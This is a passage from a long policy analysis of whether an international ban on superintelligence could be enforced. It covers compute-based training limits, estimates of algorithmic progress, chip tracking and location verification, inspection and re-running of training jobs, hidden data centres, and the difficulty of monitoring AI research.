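A conservative rule that made a developer stop whenever the confidence interval for its speed-up reached 2 could at least have avoided the argument over 1.97. From benchmark scores alone, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the rule would have required Anthropic to stop. But with an interval that wide relative to the estimate, the rule would also stop a developer whose measured speed-up was only 1.5, because the top of its interval would be about 2.2.

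## Does a limit on training compute limit capability

A limit in FLOP lets inspectors avoid most model testing, because they can add up the computation the chips perform instead. But the limit enforces a ban on superintelligence only if models trained below it stay well short of superintelligence. That assumption was fairly safe for years, but it is less safe now because developers have found several ways to make a model more capable without a bigger training run.

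### Why capability followed compute

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token of a text, and they call its average error the loss. The loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute rises, a pattern called a scaling law. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) links compute to risk through three correlations: more compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. None of these correlations is exact. For example, an ability can appear suddenly while the loss falls gradually, and larger models have done worse than smaller ones on a few tasks.

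Training compute is also a hard proxy to cheat. Training the same design on half the compute produces a weaker model, whereas a developer can often get a low benchmark score without giving up much ability. For a long time, companies that used more compute also had better models than their competitors. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a GPT-4-era article in the online AI publication Transformer, argued that leading language models had "consistently been those trained with the most compute".

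GPT-4.5 weakened that pattern. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that OpenAI released it in February 2025 and many people found it disappointing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says GPT-5 later did better on a range of benchmarks, although OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. If so, a limit set between the two models' training compute would have allowed GPT-5 while banning the weaker GPT-4.5.

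### Capability that the count misses

According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from training done after the main run, above all reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make successful approaches more likely.

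In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in the main training run. Fine-tuning, a smaller round of further training, usually took about 1% as much compute, and measuring every modified version would have been burdensome. They also accepted that later improvements could raise capability as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. A regulator who only wants to know which models to test can tolerate that gap. Under a ban, though, a developer could exploit it by following a modest main run with a huge amount of reinforcement learning, so the limit would have to cover both.

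MIRI's draft caps further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP, which is 2% of the compute OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120B. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts typical fine-tuning below 1% of the original training compute, so the cap would stop only unusually large modifications of gpt-oss-120B.

Copying from a stronger model, or distillation, can reduce training compute even further. The developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student that kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the compute. Developers normally count only the compute used to train the student. Epoch AI also points out that distillation helps a small run match what a larger run has achieved, but not surpass it. If a ban left today's models in circulation, anyone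 could use them as teachers to catch up with them, but nobody would have a superintelligence to copy.

A FLOP count also doesn't measure the quality of the data. In the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, a token of spam adds as much to the total as a token from a textbook. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data explains most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this idea by separating improvements in data from improvements in models. The older data was web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newer data came from scrapes of the whole internet, filtered by software that predicts which text will help a model learn. The data accounted for most of the gain, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

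A model can become more capable after training by reasoning for longer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that enough inference could make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as one above it. On ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score more than tripled between low and maximum reasoning effort. The gains eventually level off, and getting past that point takes substantial research. A model of GPT-4's level might not be able to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference. Legislators could count inference toward the limit as well, but then the same model would be legal or illegal depending on how somebody used it.

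### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers often measure algorithmic progress as the factor by which better methods and data reduce the training compute needed for a given capability each year. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predicted two standard collections of text. It found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is a factor of about 3 a year. The estimate covers only the main training run and ends before the first reasoning models, so it is best read as a record of past progress.

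In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a rate of about 6. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b.

Here k is how strongly capability responds to compute and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Their central values were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, so

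e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The result is very sensitive to k, which could be estimated from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Llama 2 alone implies a rate of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone implies a rate of 20. Across the three families, the plausible range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published the same month, gave the highest of the three estimates, 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Scher, who wrote it, measured how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of several capability levels, he drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new low for the compute used to reach it. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level and nearly 60-fold in a weighted average. His best guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80% confidence interval of 2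 to 200.

Some of those lines rest on two or three models, and their slopes range from 2× to 30,000× a year. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that such a wide range shows the method is unreliable, but agreed that 3× was too low for catching up. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 somebody would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, using about 1.9 × 10²³. The commenter forecast 3 × 10²³. MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is well below what DeepSeek used and well above both forecasts. If either forecast was roughly right, a developer could have obtained permission to train a model as good as one the ceiling would have ruled out a year earlier.

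The estimates differ partly because they cover different years and different kinds of progress. Ho and his co-authors tried to exclude distilled models in 2025, whereas Scher included them, reasoning that developers will copy from existing models if they can. He also scored reasoning models at their highest effort, so part of the apparent saving in training compute comes from using more compute at inference. Newer models may also have been trained more for the benchmarks. An Epoch AI newsletter by one of the researchers behind the 2024 estimate gives a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

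The catch-up rate matters most to a government that wants to stop others from reproducing today's best models. For a ban on superintelligence, the more important rate is how quickly the best models would improve if compute stopped growing. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would add about 0.3 points a year to their capability score, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. With compute growing as well, the best models had gained 0.55 a year. On those figures, a fixed limit would remove a little under half of the yearly improvement, and models trained at the limit would take about three and a half years to improve by 1.05 points, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

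### Gains that need large runs

These rates come from years when developers were also increasing training compute about fourfold a year. If some innovations work better in larger runs, a limit on compute would slow algorithmic progress as well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models with and without various improvements. Most saved less than half the compute, and the saving was about the same at every size tested.

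The main exception was the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Its advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grew from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Gundlach and his co-authors extrapolated to training runs of about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their reference point for 2023, and estimated that efficiency had increased 3,360-fold in total since 2012. The transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

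This is the best evidence that a limit would do more than the headline rates imply. Developers could not benefit from methods that help only in very large runs, and might never discover them, because such methods can look unremarkable in a small experiment. But the largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects to extrapolating the results over "five orders of magnitude". The experiments also did not cover better data or reinforcement learning, which may depend less on scale. MIRI's ceiling is about 77 times higher than the 2023 reference point, so developers who stayed below it would keep all the gains Gundlach and colleagues describe. They would lose only innovations that need more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and nobody knows how many exist.

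### A limit that has to shrink

Suppose the rate is 3 a year and stays there. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in five years' time would then produce as capable a model as a run of 3⁵ × 10²⁴, or about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, produces today. That is 24 times the threshold for the American pause. To hold capability where it is now, the parties would have to keep lowering the limit. If r is the yearly rate, the limit after t years would be

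L(t) = 10²⁴ / rᵗ,

which reaches 10²² when t = ln 100 / ln r.

| Yearly rate | Limit after one year | Limit after two years | Time until the limit reaches 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² | 2.6 years |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10²² | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 1.7 years |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 years |

The last two rows apply only to efforts to match existing models. Even at the slower rates, the limit would soon fall to 10²², the level below which MIRI's draft requires neither permission nor monitoring.

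The number of sites to watch would grow as the limit fell. About 1,000 H100s can complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and ten can complete a run of 10²² in the same time. If a country had a million H100s and its inspectors watched every cluster that could finish a forbidden run within a month, there could be at most 1,000 such clusters under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and 100,000 under a limit of 10²². The real numbers would be smaller because owners would keep most of the chips in large data centres, but inspectors would still have to consider many more places under the lower limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the amount of monitored compute has to start large or expand.

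MIRI's rule on unmonitored clusters would also have to tighten. The rule permits sixteen H100s, which would need five years to reach today's limit. To keep that time at five years, the permitted cluster would have to shrink as fast as the limit. It would be down to one H100 after two and a half years if the limit fell by a factor of 3 each year, or after a year and a half if it fell by a factor of 6.

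### A filter or a prohibition

In 2024 researchers debated compute thresholds as a tool for ordinary regulation, not for enforcing a ban on superintelligence. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. No model then in use met the 10²⁶-operation threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI, so she thought the order addressed speculative future risks.

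That last observation was soon out of date. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected that 81 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 would exceed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Her main argument has held up better, since GPT-5 and the reasoning models show that capability can change a lot without a larger main training run.

Heim and Koessler agree with Hooker that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. They defend it as a first filter because officials can estimate it before training starts and check it without seeing a company's secrets. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine which further precautions it had to take. They complain that Hooker misdescribed the existing rules, which mostly worked this way.

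The two sides have since moved closer together. Cohere, the AI company whose research lab Hooker led, based a policy paper on her essay. *The Limits of Thresholds* recommends thresholds that change over time, additional criteria and clearer rules for counting FLOP. Heim and Koessler had also wanted regulators to update thresholds and combine them with other measures. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), who share Heim and Koessler's side of the debate, still favour using compute to select models for scrutiny, but call it "imprecise" in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. In 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* drew on both sides, repeating Hooker's warning and listing inference, distillation and fine-tuning as ways around a threshold.

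Heim and Koessler's defence doesn't extend easily to a ban. They argue that a crude measure like training compute should trigger light, provisional requirements, and that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. MIRI's draft uses the same measure to prohibit training, and sets the threshold low. MIRI is willing to ban harmless models, which answers the complaint that the limit would catch too much, but not Hooker's objection that a dangerous model might need less compute than the limit allows. If the parties used compute only as a filter and relied on tests to decide what was legal, they would again need an upper bound on a model's ability, which testers can't provide.

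### Can the limit keep up?

Scher and his co-authors anticipated this drift in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft lets the parties lower the limit, and it restricts research partly to slow the drift.

Lowering the limit would help for a few years, but the parties would have to agree on how far. After one year, a delegation that put the rate at 3 would propose 3.3 × 10²³, while one that put it at 60 would propose a limit about 20 times lower. Capability would keep rising while they waited for better evidence. Once a handful of chips could exceed the limit, lowering it further would forbid more training without giving inspectors a realistic way to detect that training.

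The compute limit would therefore depend heavily on the research restrictions to hold capability down. These would be useful even if they only slowed progress. If they cut the rate from a factor of 3 a year to 1.5, the limit would take more than 11 years to fall to 10²² FLOP, instead of just over four. The halt itself might also slow progress, because researchers would have no stronger new models to copy and no larger training runs in which to test ideas. But if secret research kept the rate at 6, after five years a government could stay within the original limit and still train a model that would take nearly 10²⁸ FLOP to train today.

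## Can the chips be found and their use checked

A limit on training compute works only if inspectors know where the AI chips are and what they are doing. Few factories make the leading chips, so states could count new ones fairly easily. The millions already sold are harder to trace, and nobody has yet proved that any system can show a rival government what a chip is computing.

### Counting new chips

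NVIDIA designs most of the leading AI chips but doesn't manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. ASML delivers a few dozen a year, each costing well over $100 million.

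An inspector at a TSMC factory could record how many chips it produces and who buys them. Anyone planning a secret factory for chips of the same quality would have trouble getting the machines to make them. China is the main exception, because Chinese factories make AI chips for Huawei with older equipment. Foreign governments would need Beijing's help to count those chips.

Inspectors then have to track the chips after they leave the factory. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the traditional method of having employees watch a production run and follow the sealed crates to their destination. That is expensive and hard to do for millions of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests instead checking random samples of chips, from manufacture until destruction.

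Suppose a state has registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, or 1%. If an inspector asks to see n chips chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 95% when n is 300. If the state had moved only 100 chips, the same sample would reveal a gap just 3% of the time. Sampling is therefore good at catching large diversions, but it can't find chips that never entered the register.

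### Finding chips already sold

Baker and colleagues cite one estimate that NVIDIA shipped half a million H100s in 2023 and between 1.5 and 2 million in 2024. Any register would have to start with these and the newer chips sold since.

An appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* explains how governments could find the chips. Owners would report every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and officials would compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. Foreign inspectors would check samples of the records. According to the appendix, even a secret government programme would probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Governments could also buy chips from small owners, or offer cheap electricity to those who moved theirs to a monitored site.

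Some methods need no help from the country under suspicion. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 paper, calls these national technical means, the arms-control term for a state's own intelligence tools. They work best on large sites. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment. A data centre with several hundred thousand chips uses as much power as a small city and needs heavy transmission lines that are visible even in public satellite images. Few other buildings draw that much power, so inspectors could visit the ones that do, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants, to check that none is a disguised data centre.

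The authors of the draft rate how useful each method would be to one state checking another:

| H100-equivalents | Power for the chips alone | Satellite images | Power monitoring | Sales records | Deadline for registering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | Somewhat useful | No rating | Very useful | Day 10 |
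| 100 | 70 kW | No rating | No rating | Very useful | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kW | No rating | No rating | Very useful | Year 2 |

These ratings are judgements, not trial results, and one looks odd. For clusters of 100 chips or fewer, the authors rate sales records as very useful to foreign inspectors but only somewhat useful to the country's own authorities, even though those authorities would see all the records and the inspectors only samples.

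The deadlines closely match the time a cluster of each size would need to break the rules. On the authors' assumptions, 1,000 H100s would reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in 11.7 days, 100 would reach it in 117 days, and 16 would reach it in two years. The largest clusters are an exception because 100,000 chips would need less than three hours, so the authors want governments to be tracking every cluster above 1,000 chips before the agreement takes effect. The two-year deadline for the smallest clusters is also hard to reconcile with the 120 days allowed in the draft's articles.

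Large data centres hold most of the world's AI chips, so authorities could register most of the computing power within days. That projection is based on a curve fitted to known clusters, so it can't account for secret ones.

Smuggled chips leave another gap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reported an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers took about 100,000 export-controlled chips into China in one year. Depending on the assumptions, the number could be from tens of thousands to a million. MIRI's draft says smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China in total, but cites no source. Erich Grunewald, an AI policy researcher, estimated that smuggled chips provided between a tenth and a half of China's AI training capacity.

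An American negotiator with only these figures couldn't tell whether a Chinese declaration had left out ten thousand chips or several hundred thousand. Even ten thousand would matter, because under MIRI's assumptions that many chips could reach MIRI's training ceiling in about 1.2 days.

### Chips that report their location

A chip can help prove where it is. A server sends it a random message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less shows that the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that regulators could use the results to direct their investigations and look for missing chips.

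Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, and a correct reply would then not prove where the chip was. They propose identifying chips by physical differences in the hardware, which worked up to 100% of the time in small-scale tests. Knowing a chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that a developer could rent capacity in another country.

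Most existing chips would need new software to report their location. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes bundling this software with security updates. Owners could decline to install the updates, and the authors don't expect this method to stop a determined state.

China distrusts such features. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*, China points to a 2025 episode in which NVIDIA drew criticism after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. The objection is reasonable, because a foreign government that can switch off an illegal data centre could also switch off a lawful one during a crisis.

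MIRI's researchers mention mutual kill switches, with which the United States and China could each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. But either government might worry that the other would use its switch first. Baker and colleagues describe a milder arrangement, in which chips need regular licences to keep working. The inspected country would issue the licences for its own chips, and the other side would see each licence but could not refuse it.

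### What inspectors would have to establish

Finding a data centre is only part of the task. Baker and colleagues break verification down into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

- The operator has described its computing jobs accurately.
- Those jobs follow the rules.
- The data centre has done no large undeclared jobs.
- The state has no large hidden data centres.

A cheat would choose whichever of the four claims was easiest to fake, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance for that claim. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 30% of hidden sites, a cheat would build a hidden site and face a 30% chance of being caught. Better monitoring at the declared sites would not raise that chance.

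Baker and his co-authors consider only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of AI chips running for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months at 40% of their peak speed would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is four times MIRI's ceiling and 400 times the level at which its draft requires monitoring. Some of the methods might work on smaller jobs, but methods that rely on samples or approximate measurements could miss violations that MIRI wants to stop.

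### Telling training from inference

Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would first check whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. During conventional training, large groups of chips work in step and repeatedly exchange corrections to the model's parameters, which produces regular patterns in power use and network traffic. Chips serving customers usually work in smaller groups, and their load rises and falls with demand. Inspectors could look for these differences with meters and sensors, without seeing the model.

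Baker and colleagues treat this method only as a supplement to others, because it is too coarse to separate permitted from forbidden training. Reinforcement learning makes the two even harder to tell apart, because a model being trained on problems can look from the outside like one in ordinary use.

### Re-running part of a job

A more precise check starts with the operator's own account of what its chips did. Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme of this kind in 2023 for enforcing rules on large training runs. Baker and colleagues build on it and on other research into proving how somebody trained a model. For a training run, the check would work as follows:

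1. The operator records the code and data and saves copies of the model at regular intervals.
2. Inspectors choose pairs of consecutive copies at random and repeat the training between them on secure computers.
3. They compare their result with the operator's later copy, allowing for small differences caused by the hardware.
4. They run further tests for forged records. For example, a model normally remembers the data it has just seen better than older data.

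To check inference, inspectors would regenerate a random sample of the model's answers. According to Free Times, the company Amodo Design is developing this method to confirm that a data centre is using an approved model.

Random checks are likely to miss a forgery if very little of the record is false. Suppose an operator passed off parts of two training runs as one. The only false interval might be the join between them, and if there were 10,000 intervals, 100 random checks would have a 1% chance of finding it. Inspectors would therefore also need a test that takes little enough computation to run on every interval. Researchers have tried such tests only in limited experiments, and nobody has proved that they would catch a new type of forgery.

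A model may not repeat its answers exactly, because computers round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can produce a slightly different total. Baker and colleagues list six causes of such differences and a fairly simple way to remove each, such as using whole-number arithmetic. Storing the questions and answers for inspection would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model.

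### Accounting for the chips' time

An operator could describe some jobs honestly and leave out others. To detect this, inspectors would compare the declared work with the total time the chips were active:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation).

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, and small errors in estimating it can hide a large amount of computation. Suppose 10,000 H100s are active for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation they would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP. If the operator declared that amount and the inspectors assumed 40%, the declared work would appear to account for all the chip-hours. But if the operator's engineers had actually reached 50%, that work would have taken only four-fifths of the time, leaving 1.44 million chip-hours. That is enough for another 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than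 twice MIRI's ceiling.

To be safe, inspectors could assume high utilisation, but then honest operators with less efficient software would look guilty. Power meters would help somewhat, although the amount of computation per unit of electricity varies with the chip and the job. Baker and colleagues conclude that monitoring from outside the chip is best for agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared computing, but in a large data centre a small fraction is enough to break MIRI's limit.

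### Secure hardware

The chips could keep the records themselves. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. This software could log the code, model and data that the chip used, then sign a certificate with a secret key. A protected counter would show how many certificates the chip had issued, so the operator could not delete one unnoticed.

NVIDIA, Huawei and Google have built or announced Confidential Computing features, which can run an agreed test on a model without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. The UK AI Security Institute piloted some of them with the AI company Anthropic. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is building software for secure areas of AI chips that would confirm whether a chip is running a particular model or training one. Free Times reports that the software would give only a yes or no answer, that neither Lucid's method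 nor Amodo's can detect training in hidden data centres, and that both depend on the goodwill of whoever is being inspected.

Lucid's answer would also be only as reliable as the chip underneath, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification. In 2024, by Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies. The threat would be greater under a treaty, because the inspected state might control the data centre and have the chip designer's help. Companies usually can't repair flaws in the hardware itself after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

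### Watching and limiting network links

Inspectors could also tap the network connecting the chips, copying a random sample of the data to check whether it matches the declared job. They would have to sample because each connection between servers can carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds. Connections between individual chips are faster still, and tapping them would mean redesigning advanced hardware. Nobody yet has a reliable way to show from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

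*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes logging a cluster's inputs and outputs as raw evidence for later checks. It does not address which jobs to permit or how to find undeclared chips.

Limiting the speed of network links would require much less analysis. At two bytes per parameter, a complete set of corrections for a model with 100 billion parameters is 200 gigabytes. A link of one gigabit per second would take about 27 minutes to carry it, but well under a millisecond to carry a thousand-word answer. Slow links between groups of servers would therefore hold back large-scale training without affecting customers much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists bandwidth limiters among the equipment that governments should prepare for monitored sites. The limiters would not stop anyone from training a model small enough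 to fit within one group of servers, and would be less effective against methods that exchange corrections less often.

### Six layers and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues group these methods, and others that rely on people, into six layers. Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, and using several would provide backup if one failed.

| Layer | What it could reveal | What it could miss | State of preparation |
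|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code and data each chip used | Activity on chips whose security a state has broken | Early versions exist but are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Traffic that does not fit the declared job | Activity inside a server, if the tap is outside it | The best versions need new hardware, and the analysis is unsolved |
| Sensors and re-running | False records and unexplained chip time | Jobs within the margin of error, and new kinds of forgery | Needs suitable sensors, secure computers and better tests |
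| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that employees know about | A small, loyal or closely watched team | Could begin with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict one another | People who lie well | Could begin with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret plans, without the other state's permission | Whatever the other state protects from spies | Already operating |

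The technical layers also need a way to find hidden sites. Security features in chips would rely on the chips refusing forbidden jobs, while taps and sensors would rely on either locked servers or tracking each chip from the factory.

If each of the six layers had an even chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. In practice, some would fail together. A small, loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and monitoring devices are no use at a site where nobody has installed them. But the layers can also protect one another, because a state that wanted to tamper with chips or sensors would need engineers to do it, and one of them might report it.

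Baker and his co-authors expect that states could evade the technical layers until there is "substantial progress" on research and infrastructure. They would start with pilot projects, then have expert teams attack the designs, and only then manufacture the equipment. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports enormous disagreement about verification hardware that could satisfy rival states. Optimists think tens of millions of dollars and two years would bring it to production at scale, while pessimists think it is impossible.

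*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes one scheme as workable. Governments would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and create a separate data centre, verified by both sides, for sensitive calculations. This would avoid relying on the security of the AI chips themselves, but somebody would still have to build the equipment and test it against a capable opponent. Little money has gone into this work. Baker and colleagues mention a $4.1 million grant round in 2024 for one family of devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. According to Free Times, the US government's position in 2026 was that verification tools were not mature enough to support an international treaty.

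### Hidden data centres

A site with 100,000 chips would be very difficult to keep secret. It would need a large building, a substation, heavy power lines and a cooling system. Hundreds of people would probably know something about its construction, supplies or operation. Unusual construction might make the site harder to see from above, but the specialist contractors it required would give intelligence agencies more people to approach.

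Clusters become harder to detect from physical signs at around 1,000 chips. The chips in a cluster that size need about 700 kilowatts, roughly as much as several hundred American homes, and many ordinary businesses use that much electricity. Such a cluster could reach MIRI's ceiling within a month. MIRI's researchers rate satellites only somewhat useful at this size and don't count on power monitoring. At 100 chips, they rely on sales records, inspections and human sources.

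Whether the chips can be found depends on how much computing power a dangerous system would need. If it would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months, satellites could find the site, and foreign governments might have time to respond. But if better methods cut the requirement to a third each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,000 in a little over four years, and by then its physical signs could be too faint to rely on.

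Splitting the training among many sites could have the same effect much sooner. Ten sites with 100 chips each would have as much computing power as one site with 1,000, but none would stand out in a satellite image. The sites would still have to exchange data, and if the links between them were slow, the same run might need more chips or more time. Baker and colleagues observe that developers are increasingly succeeding at spreading training over many smaller clusters.

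Counting chips would remain effective, because splitting a cluster doesn't change how many chips its owner needs. If a register showed 1,000 chips missing, the gap would be equally worrying whether the chips were in one building or ten. More sites would also usually involve more people who might report them. But the register would have to be fairly complete, and smuggling has already made that difficult in China. If developers learned to train advanced models on thousands of ordinary consumer devices, tracking AI chips would no longer help, and Baker and colleagues think only the layers that rely on people might still work.

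## Can a ban on AI research be monitored

Counting chips can restrain capability only as long as a dangerous system needs many of them, and research keeps reducing the number needed. MIRI's draft therefore forbids some research as well as large training runs. The research ban is probably the draft's most contested part, because inspectors would have to look for ideas, which leave few physical traces, and governments would have to punish people for studying and publishing them.

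*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that a single discovery can be worth years of steady progress. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress. Inspectors would get little warning of another jump like that. If home computers ever became powerful enough to train dangerous models, the authors doubt that governments could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

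*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives an example of how better methods can reduce the computing needed to train a model. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million, on better chips, for a Llama 3.1 model that performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but even if the true number was double, DeepSeek would still have used less than a fifth as many chip-hours as Meta.

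### How much compute an idea takes

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), MIRI's Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, tried to measure how much computing power such research needs. He listed 36 innovations used in the main training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which he chose because their developers had described them in unusual detail. For each innovation, he found the original research paper, added up the compute for every model trained for it, and noted the speed of the hardware. The research behind the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on eight older chips whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's.

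About half of the innovations needed no more than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s could do that much computation in under four days. They cost roughly $250,000 in 2025 and draw less than six kilowatts. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

MIRI's training limits would have done little to stop this work. According to Barnett's appendix, none of the 36 innovations took as much as 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's ceiling, and 24 took less than 10²², the level at which monitoring starts. Nine took almost no computation, although some needed many chips for a short time. Researchers used hardware equal to about 480 H100s, for example, to test one way of dividing a model among chips. Inspectors would be much more likely to notice that kind of experiment.

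Barnett counted only what researchers reported in the original papers. He left out failed experiments, earlier work the papers built on, and most later tests at larger scale. He also left out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything developers do after the main training run. His totals are therefore lower bounds on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed, because researchers with fewer chips would have used less. The appendix gives no hardware figure for 13 of the 36 innovations, including ten of the twelve that took more than 10²² FLOP, so the claim about eight H100s rests mainly on innovations that took less compute. The claim about total computation is better supported, since half of the full list took less than 10²¹ FLOP.

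Research has also come to require more computation. Excluding innovations that took almost none, the FLOP used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, a typical innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. But the leading laboratories had plenty of chips in those years and little reason to use fewer. A team in hiding would have to look for experiments that need less computation, and the trend does not show that the team would fail to find any.

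### Testing ideas at scale

Small experiments rarely show whether an idea is worth using. Scher cites AI engineers who say that many ideas work well in small tests and then fail in larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important improvements show their full value only at scale. A covert team would therefore have to find more chips for larger tests, which would make the team easier to detect, or risk a long training run on unproven methods.

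It is unclear how much this would slow a covert team. Scher writes that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute holds back research at the leading companies, and that studies disagree. If a shortage slows research a great deal, monitoring chips would achieve much of what a research ban is meant to achieve, but if it has little effect, a small team could make important advances without attracting attention.

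### How many people matter

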